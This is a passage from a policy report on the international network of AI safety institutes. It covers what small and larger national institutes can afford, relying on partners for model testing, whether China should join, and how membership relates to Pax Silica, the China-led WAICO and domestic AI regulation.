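| Grants | 5% | $0.40 million |
| Travel and other small items | 1% | $0.05 million |

The first line pays for about 12 people at $199,000 each. An institute that did more of its own research and spent 60% of its budget on staff could employ 23, within the 20 to 30 that CSIS found at established institutes in 2024. NIST's proportions are for expanding an agency that already has buildings and managers, so a new institute might have to spend more on both.

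Canada keeps its institute's payroll small by having two outside organisations handle the research. The institute's office in the industry department does policy and international work. CIFAR, a research organisation, funds independent scientists, and the National Research Council carries out projects that the government chooses. By late 2025 the council had 13 of these projects under way, on subjects such as deepfake detection and autonomous agents.

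### What each budget could buy

The small office could give the country a seat in the network, regular contact with foreign specialists, and the chance to object to a draft. It could also get the country's language included in a test and provide someone competent to judge the answers, as Kenya's small team did. It could pass on what it learned to ministries and local companies.

With two specialists, it would struggle to lead part of an exercise or bring a ready-made text to the negotiations, and a developer would have little reason to show it an unreleased model.

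An institute on Singapore's scale could do the first two, because Singapore has done them on about a tenth of Britain's budget. It could also test products for its own government, which may benefit the country more than anything it does in the Network. Early access to frontier models would remain doubtful.

The cost of computing could also become a problem. In MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026), AISI cautions that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive". A model may fail a hacking task on a small computing budget and succeed on a larger one, so a cheap test can make it look safer than it is. AISI has priority access to a public computing programme worth more than £1.5 billion. The small office has $25,000, which is enough to take part in a shared language test, but a hacking test run on that budget could give false comfort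 about a frontier model.

### The same few people

Joint exercises take specialists away from domestic work, and a new institute usually has plenty of that. Australia's institute has to test new models, support regulators and help shape international rules on $5.1 million a year. Ayres and Charlton also want it to publish research for industry, academics and the public. Weatherall reports that a much larger budget had strong support at a Sydney forum on AI safety.

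The Network is also one of many bodies that need these people's time. CSIS listed the G7, the UN, the OECD, the Global Partnership on AI and the standards organisation ISO, and noted that all draw on a small group of officials with some expertise in AI. Since then, the UN has added a scientific panel on AI, which published a report in July 2026, and governments have taken on follow-up work from the Paris Declaration.

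Suppose a country takes part in six such forums, each with two meetings a year, and sends two specialists to every meeting. If each specialist spends a week preparing and a week attending, that takes eight weeks of specialist time per forum, or 48 weeks a year in all. If a specialist works 44 weeks a year, that is 9% of specialist time at an institute with 12 specialists and 55% at a small office with two.

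The country can reduce this by sending one person, or by sending diplomats to the less technical forums. It can also reuse work from one forum in another. CSIS noted that the G7's code of conduct tells developers to evaluate risks but gives little guidance on how, and suggested that the Network could supply methods. An official who helped write the Network's guidance could then take it to the G7 or the OECD. *Safer together* recommends that the Network choose carefully which UN processes to join, partly to protect its technical focus.

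### Secrets and hiring rules

Neither budget above includes much for security. A country that wanted to receive dangerous test results would need vetted staff, separate computers and secure storage. These requirements are hardest for small teams to meet. If only one of two specialists has clearance, nobody can read a secret warning when that person is away. Vetting can also rule out foreign applicants, who may be among the best available. The small office could reasonably decline sensitive material altogether, but it would then give up one of the few things only members can read.

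Government hiring rules can be just as limiting. The highest salary among NIST's 34 proposed posts is $169,279, well below what leading AI companies pay experienced researchers. Recruitment is also slow. NIST expects the 34 posts to provide only 25 people's worth of work in the first year because some will be vacant. If an office has three staff, two of them scientists, losing one scientist for six months removes a quarter of its specialist time that year.

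Bureaucracy, like low pay, can make it harder to recruit staff. Under new US guidance, NIST cannot spend federal money on publishing research unless a law requires publication or an agency approves it in advance. Scientists who need publications for their careers may look for work elsewhere. Good Ancestors' poll of Australian specialists found that bureaucracy put off more of them than low funding did.

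AISI describes itself as "like a startup in the government". It has hired its chief technology officer from OpenAI and senior scientists who led teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Its large budget and early access to models must have helped it recruit, so a smaller country that copied its hiring rules could still get fewer applicants.

### Relying on another institute

A country can manage with fewer specialists if it doesn't try to test everything itself. One institute might concentrate on hacking and another on fraud or AI-generated content, and each could use the others' results. *Safer together* argues that this would reduce competition for scarce staff and money.

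Canada already does some of this. It leads the Network's work on AI-generated content with Australia, and its domestic programme includes research on fake evidence in the courts, so the same researchers can contribute to both. In July 2025 it also signed a C$1 million partnership with AISI to fund research on alignment, which means making AI systems behave as their developers and users intend. That is a tenth of the Canadian institute's average annual budget.

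*Safer together* also gives the main objection, which is that partners may stop cooperating after a change of government or a diplomatic dispute. A country should therefore specialise only if

*yearly saving > yearly chance of losing the partner × cost of losing it*

If relying on a partner's hacking tests saves a country $1.5 million a year, and the partner has a 10% chance of withdrawing each year, the arrangement saves money on average as long as a withdrawal would cost less than $15 million. A gap in research on labelling AI-generated images would probably cost less than that, but a gap in warnings about attacks on hospitals could cost far more.

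The American centre shows that a partner can become less useful without formally withdrawing. In its 2027 budget request, NIST planned for the centre to publish four rapid evaluations a year of frontier models on its existing budget, or eight with the requested increase. By August 2026 Congress was asking why the centre had stopped publishing its reports, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press story. The centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, had also lost staff and had no permanent director. Two former officials said its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

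The centre may still share results privately with other members. But a small country that had planned to rely on the centre's published evaluations would have had to replace them within months, which is less time than it takes to hire a team.

Other partnerships have lasted. Canada and Britain renewed theirs in October 2026, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security* (2026). Britain has planned its institute's budget to 2030, whereas Congress decides the American centre's budget every year. Britain therefore looks like the safer partner, though a later government could change the plan.

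A country can limit the risk by keeping at least one person who knows how to run the partner's tests. In the example above, this would reduce the saving from $1.5 million to about $1.3 million. The arrangement would work best with open-source tools such as Inspect, which the country could still use if the partner left.

### What a new member costs the others

A new member may take up more of existing members' time than it saves them. They have to explain the grading rules, check the new team's work and wait for its comments on drafts. CSIS also thought a larger group would be less able to move quickly and agree.

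The ten members would save less by expanding than they might expect. An eleventh member would cut each one's share of a $1 million test from $100,000 to about $90,900, saving the original ten about $91,000 in total, enough to pay for roughly five and a half months of one specialist's time. If training the newcomer takes more staff time than that, the others lose money on the first test, and they lose more if the newcomer cannot pay its share. Later tests should go better because the new team will need less help.

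Each new member also makes consensus harder, because one more government has to approve every joint text. With twenty members, the July 2026 guidance might have taken longer to agree on or included less.

In return, a newcomer can bring something the group lacks. CSIS thought developing countries might notice risks that the current members and their companies had missed. India could have provided its own graders for Hindi and Telugu, which would have spared Canada and Singapore the work and probably improved the results.

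These costs are a good argument for CSIS's proposal that applicants show a minimum of expertise before joining, but it is hard to decide what to measure. Requiring every member to have an institute would have excluded Australia and Kenya in 2024, and both went on to do useful work. It would also push small countries to spend millions on an institute to qualify for a membership that costs a fraction of that.

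It would be better to require each country to name two people who can evaluate a model or grade its answers, and to commit to contributing to one exercise or document a year. The small office could meet this requirement. Countries that could not meet it might start as observers, as in the proposals for tiers of membership, or take part in a single exercise first, so that the rule does not shut out those with the most to learn.

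Applicants would also need to know the terms of membership. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada notes that members made decisions about the Network's governance in Vancouver in 2025, but the members have not published those decisions. A finance ministry therefore cannot tell whether the $684,000 office would be enough to qualify.

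## Political alignment and freedom of action

A foreign ministry may worry more about being associated with the other members than about the cost of a small office. The United States hosted the Network's launch and announced its first members, most of which are American allies, and China has never belonged. A government that trades heavily with both powers may fear that joining will look like taking sides, or will eventually force it to do so.

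### Rules, signals and dependence

The Network puts no formal limits on its members' foreign policy. Members have made no binding promises to one another, so a member could test models with a Chinese university, pass an AI law that the US government dislikes or stop attending meetings without breaking any rule.

Political signals are harder to avoid. NIST lists countering "authoritarian influence" among its reasons for taking part, and others may assume that a Singaporean or Kenyan official who attends for help with test methods shares that purpose. Staying out can send a signal too. The Strategist's *As tensions grow, an Australian AI safety institute is a no-brainer* (2025), from an Australian security think tank, argued that Australia should build the institute it had promised in Seoul because this was a bad time to break commitments to partners such as Britain, South Korea and the EU.

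Dependence on a stronger country limits a government's freedom whether or not it joins a network. Canada, which is a member, and New Zealand, which is not, both lost access to two American models in June 2026. The Strategist noted that governments have used an ally's dependence as leverage in other areas of security, and said an Australian institute would make the country less dependent on others for AI safety expertise. An institute would do that, but Australian hospitals and banks would still depend on American companies for their models.

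### Why China is outside

Neither China nor the Network seems to have explained China's absence. China signed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023 but not the Seoul Statement of Intent, from which the Network grew. China also had no obvious government-backed body for the Network to invite in 2024.

By 2025 China had a more plausible counterpart to the institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, called its emergence a pivotal moment for China's governance of frontier AI. The Strategist wrote that China had also signalled that it intended to work with the Western institutes. The lack of a counterpart therefore no longer explains much of China's absence from the network, and American opposition probably explains more. The network works by consensus, so the United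 States could presumably block an invitation.

China's absence means the Network has no official link to the developers of some of the world's most widely used models. Alibaba's Qwen family passed three billion downloads in six months, compared with 418 million for Google's Gemma and 227 million for Meta's Llama in 2026, according to The Next Web's *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose*. The gap is large, although downloads exaggerate the number of users because one company's servers may fetch the same model many times.

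The Network can still test Chinese models that anyone can download, without asking Beijing. Yet the three models it has named in its joint exercises were American or French. If members chose a Chinese model for the next exercise, they would still lack early access to unreleased Chinese models, information about what the developer had already tested, and an official contact in China if they found something dangerous.

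### The case for and against Chinese membership

The best reason to admit a Chinese institute is that people in member countries already use Chinese models. Its staff could help other testers understand those models and report faults to Chinese developers. Guidance would also be more likely to be adopted in China if Chinese evaluators had helped write it. Without their involvement, companies that sell in both China and member countries may end up with two sets of tests.

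Discussing AI safety with China is politically acceptable in Washington. At a summit in May 2026, the two governments said they would resume AI safety talks that had been on hold since 2024, Chatham House reported. If those talks stall, a technical group could keep specialists in contact.

Secrecy is the main argument against admitting China. Developers already hesitate to let one institute pass their information to nine others, and they would share even less if one of the recipients were Chinese. Some test methods are also sensitive. Instructions for drawing out a model's full hacking ability help a defender measure the danger, but they would also help a foreign government use the model for attacks.

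A Chinese member would also make consensus harder and might lead the United States to leave. Most members would then lose more than they gained, because American companies build many of the strongest models and the US institute wrote much of the framework for the July guidance. It is also unclear how far CnAISDA could speak for the Chinese government.

Most of these objections concern full membership. Under an arrangement like the observer tier that Adan and colleagues proposed in 2024, a Chinese institute could comment on public guidance or join a single exercise on an open-weight model without seeing anything secret. Members also seem to share few secrets through the Network, which slightly weakens the objection about secrecy. But the United States would still have to agree, and it has shown no sign of doing so.

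Individual members do not have to wait for the Network to agree before working with institutes outside it. For example, nothing in the Network's public documents stops Singapore from running a joint test with a Chinese institute, though its American partners might then share less information with it.

### Pax Silica

Pax Silica is a US-led initiative to secure the supply chains behind AI, including minerals, energy, chips, factories and data centres. Seven countries signed its founding declaration in December 2025: Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. All except Israel also belong to the Network. A Singapore academic quoted in Fortune (2025) said Japan and South Korea were chosen because they make advanced chips, Australia for its critical minerals, and Britain for its contributions to standards and intelligence.

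Pax Silica grew quickly. It had 24 members in June 2026, according to the Indian news agency IANS in *PaxSilica AI Alliance Grows to 24 Nations* (2026), and 25 signatories by August, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026). The EU signed in June. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) lists safer supply chains and new opportunities for European business among the reasons for joining.

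Members of Pax Silica hope for investment, factories and easier trade, which the Network does not offer. One of its projects, Pax Pass, is meant to speed valuable AI goods through Panama by checking cargo and assessing its risks. Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge of Pax Silica, calls it "an action platform, not another international bureaucracy", according to Prokerala's *US launches Pax Silica AI partnership* (2026).

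Pax Silica's founding declaration is non-binding, as Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI, noted when it signed. But Pax Silica makes political demands that the Network does not. In June 2026, 35 countries signed a separate AI Opportunity Statement, which commits them to favor pro-growth policies over strict regulation, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). A government drafting an AI law could find that commitment awkward.

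Ten countries went further on 15 November by signing the San Francisco Declaration. They agreed on a common framework for identifying sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure and promised to protect them together, for example against theft or purchase by hostile actors. The Hitavada's *Ahead of QUAD* (2026) lists the signatories as the seven founders plus India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. The agreement will have five working groups and no immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026).

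Restrictions could still come later, because once ten governments agree that a technology is sensitive, any one of them will find it harder to sell it to China. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that some Indian commentators had already described Pax Silica as a "club" whose members could enforce chokepoints in the chip supply chain.

### The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization

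China leads the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which 29 countries founded in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The Chinese foreign ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter and promotes "beneficial, safe and fair" AI. The ministry names Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan and Russia among the signatories.

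WAICO's founders also included Brazil, Serbia and ten African countries, but not India, according to the Washington Examiner's *China's AI strength is growing as America stunts our own*. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records that Brunei, Iran, Sudan, Togo and Vietnam signed on 31 July. WAICO had 38 members within about a month of its founding.

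WAICO's aims include wider access to AI technologies and services, according to RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026). Semafor reported that Xi Jinping also pledged to use WAICO to help align global rules and technical standards. This could eventually make it a rival to the Network as a source of guidance. China has also promised 5,000 AI training places for developing countries, though The Next Web notes that only state media have reported the figure.

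| | The Network | Pax Silica | WAICO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading country | Britain, as coordinator | United States | China |
| Form | Informal group | Non-binding declaration | Organisation founded by an international agreement |
| Size | 10 members | 25 signatories in August 2026 | 38 founding members |
| Main attraction | Shared tests and guidance | Investment and supply chain projects | Access to technology, training |

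WAICO looks like the most formal of the three, since governments sign an agreement and then ratify it. *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization, With 38 Founding Members* (Mchunu, 2026) reports that China has done so. The foreign ministry's account of the signing does not mention fees, voting rules or members' duties, so a government should read the agreement itself before judging how risky it is to join.

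### Countries in more than one group

If joining the Network closed doors, its members would be missing from other groups that wanted them. The pattern so far looks like this:

| Groups | Countries |
|---|---|
| All three | Singapore, reportedly |
| The Network and Pax Silica | Australia, EU, Japan, South Korea, United Kingdom, United States |
| The Network only | Canada, France, Kenya |
| Pax Silica and WAICO | Kazakhstan |
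| Pax Silica only | India, Israel, Norway and others |
| WAICO only | Ethiopia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Russia and others |

Official and news accounts name only some of WAICO's members, so a few countries may belong in a different row. The EU's signature on Pax Silica also covers France to some extent, and Canada attended the launch as an observer.

Members of the Network clearly tend to be members of Pax Silica too, probably because the United States trusts them. But neither membership requires the other. India and Norway joined Pax Silica without being in the Network, and Kenya is in the Network but has not signed Pax Silica.

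Singapore is the most informative case because it may show that a country can belong to the Network, help found an American supply chain initiative and still join the Chinese-led WAICO. However, the evidence for its WAICO membership is weaker than for the other two, and the Chinese foreign ministry does not name it in its short list of signatories. If Singapore is not a member, no country is known to belong to both the Network and WAICO. Even that would not prove that the Network kept anyone out of WAICO, since Britain and Japan had their own reasons to avoid a Chinese-led group.

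Kazakhstan signed Pax Silica in late June and the WAICO agreement three weeks later, so even joining Pax Silica did not rule out joining WAICO. Washington was unhappy about such overlap. The State Department drafted a letter warning the 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement against "duplicative initiatives" and telling them that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing". The draft did not name China or WAICO, and the department had not sent it when The Next Web reported on it.

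The letter would have gone to countries because they had signed the AI Opportunity Statement, not because they belonged to the Network. There is no public case of either great power punishing a country for Network membership. A government worried about its freedom of action should therefore examine Pax Silica and WAICO more closely than the Network.

### Aligning or coordinating

A June 2026 Chatham House article described two options for middle powers without access to models like Mythos. They could align with the United States or China, offering data, energy or preferential treatment in return for access and infrastructure, or they could coordinate with one another.

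A middle power may want to align with the United States or China because the next big advance in AI hacking will probably come from a company in one of those countries. Alignment has also benefited some countries at home. The United Arab Emirates, for instance, got nationwide access to a chatbot through OpenAI's programme for partner countries.

Chatham House nevertheless preferred coordination, because political alignment does not guarantee access to the best models in a crisis, and a new data centre does little to protect a country from cyberattacks. Nine days later, a US order cut off foreign users of Anthropic's models, which supported the point about access. The article recommended that countries strengthen the Network, share threat information with companies, negotiate with developers as a bloc, and prepare private channels for emergencies, perhaps in Singapore, Switzerland or Britain.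 Such a bloc would have some bargaining power because developers want trusted customers and stable systems.

The order also showed that a bloc of middle powers can share what its members know, but that this does not give them a model none of them has.

Another Chatham House paper, *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026), describes a less stark choice. Countries can specialise in part of the AI supply chain, align with a superpower, share sovereignty with other countries, or hedge by using AI from several places. Most of the Network's members do more than one of these. Japan, for example, belongs to both the Network and Pax Silica.

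Countries can also coordinate after aligning. The Asia Society (2026) suggests that the countries of ASEAN, the Southeast Asian bloc, could bargain together within Pax Silica. They might ask for local processing of minerals, a share of the technology in new industrial zones, or notice before Washington restricts partners' access to frontier models. The Network's delegates made nearly the same request for notice in Seoul, but the ASEAN countries would have minerals and factories to offer. Coordination is difficult because several ASEAN countries were set to make separate mineral deals with Washington before signing a regional digital trade agreement that could have given them a common position.

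### The brokerage argument

Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, makes a more ambitious case for countries in the middle. Tran calls them "technological swing states", meaning countries with real technical ability that are not firmly tied to either power. The argument has four steps:

1. Nobody can fully see how an advanced model works. Even a person with a complete copy may not be able to trace why it gave an answer, and developers and governments have reasons to keep much of the rest secret.
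2. Regulators therefore rely on audits, certificates and records instead of looking inside the model.
3. The United States and China cannot credibly check each other's AI or each other's promises about it.
4. A country with good institutions and ties to both can do some of the checking, or translate between their rules, and gain influence by doing so.

If Tran is right, testing skill is a diplomatic asset that countries can build cheaply through the Network. The first two steps of Tran's argument are convincing. The Network exists largely because outside testing is one of the few ways to learn what a model can do.

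There is much less evidence for the last step. Tran studies South Korea, Singapore and India, and none of the three cases shows a country checking one great power's AI to the other's satisfaction. South Korea's leverage came from chips. More than half of its chip exports went to China in 2024, and it persuaded Washington to let Samsung and SK Hynix keep sending American equipment to their Chinese factories. In 2025 the Trump administration signalled that it might withdraw that permission. Tran acknowledges that three cases are only a start and does not claim that a central position leads directly to influence.

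To check AI models as a broker between the United States and China, a country could test open-weight models from both without permission, but neither government has to give it access to secret models. Joining the Network might also make the broker less credible in Beijing if Chinese officials see the Network as an American project. There seems to be no public evidence on whether they see it that way.

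### Singapore, Kenya and India

Singapore fits Tran's argument best. Tran calls its approach "selective alignment", which means working with different partners on different subjects. Singapore can do this more easily than South Korea because its strengths are in data, cybersecurity and standards, where changing partners is easier than moving a chip factory. It has also led part of every joint exercise in the Network, so others have reason to trust its testers.

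Singapore has not had to choose between aligning with the United States and coordinating with China, but avoiding that choice may be getting harder. The San Francisco Declaration commits it to protecting sensitive technology with the United States, and Chinese partners may wonder how that will affect joint research.

Kenya has less to trade. It is not in Pax Silica, and official and news accounts do not name it among WAICO's members. Coordinating through the Network is attractive because it takes little money and no minerals or chips. But Kenya is the only African country in the Network, while WAICO began with ten African members. Ethiopia, one of those ten, said its membership reflected its commitment to international cooperation on AI, according to Xinhua's *Ethiopia commits to enhanced global AI cooperation with WAICO membership* (2026). Kenya gave much the same reason for joining the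 Network.

If Kenya wants training or cheaper AI services as well as contact with Western testers, it could consider joining WAICO while staying in the Network. It cannot yet be the kind of broker Tran describes, because it has no record of running its own tests in the joint exercises. But it might be able to play a smaller version of that role. Kenyan testers could compare American and Chinese open models in Swahili and publish the results, which would be useful to neighbouring countries whichever models they use.

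India is not a member of the Network, but it has signed both Pax Silica and the San Francisco Declaration. It evidently did not need to join the testing institutes to move closer to the United States, and being outside the Network did not keep it neutral.

Tran credits India with influencing the wording of AI negotiations. As host of the G20 in 2023, India moved discussion of AI towards development and inclusion, and similar wording appeared in later negotiations. India may have influenced that wording, but many developing countries wanted it too. India is also absent from WAICO, where many of those countries now meet, which makes it harder for India to speak for them.

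### Institutes, laws and trade retaliation

Australia's debate raised a different worry, that the United States might punish a country for regulating AI. In March 2025 an American industry group whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta complained to the Trump administration about Australia's proposed rules for high-risk AI. In the same submission, it urged Trump to bring an Australian law on news payments into the two countries' trade dispute.

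The Strategist concluded that an Australian AI Act had merit but might be politically difficult, whereas an institute would let Australia protect its interests and work with allies without the same risk. That is plausible, since an institute without regulatory powers places little burden on American companies and may help them find faults in their systems. However, the article's evidence is a lobby group's request, which does not show that Washington would have acted on it.

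A country can run into political trouble even if it avoids regulation. Britain's institute could not compel companies to do anything, but in September 2026 the White House still asked them to withhold new models from it.

The opposite worry is that a voluntary network becomes a substitute for law. A minister who wants to avoid a dispute with Washington can cite the institute, the meetings and the shared guidance as proof that the government is dealing with AI, while companies remain free to refuse a test. The risk is greatest where an institute appeals to the government because nobody objects to it.

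Members of the Network can still regulate AI. The Network includes the EU, which has its AI Act, and South Korea, whose AI Framework Act of January 2025 sets risk-management duties for high-impact AI. These examples do not show whether membership has made other governments slower to regulate. The AI Opportunity Statement is a more direct source of pressure, because its signatories accept a preference for lighter rules.

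The institute and legislation can support each other, and The Strategist did not present the institute as a replacement for legislation. Lawmakers who want to require testing need people who know which tests are worth requiring. An institute could also report each year on which companies refused its requests, so that parliament would know where voluntary cooperation had failed.
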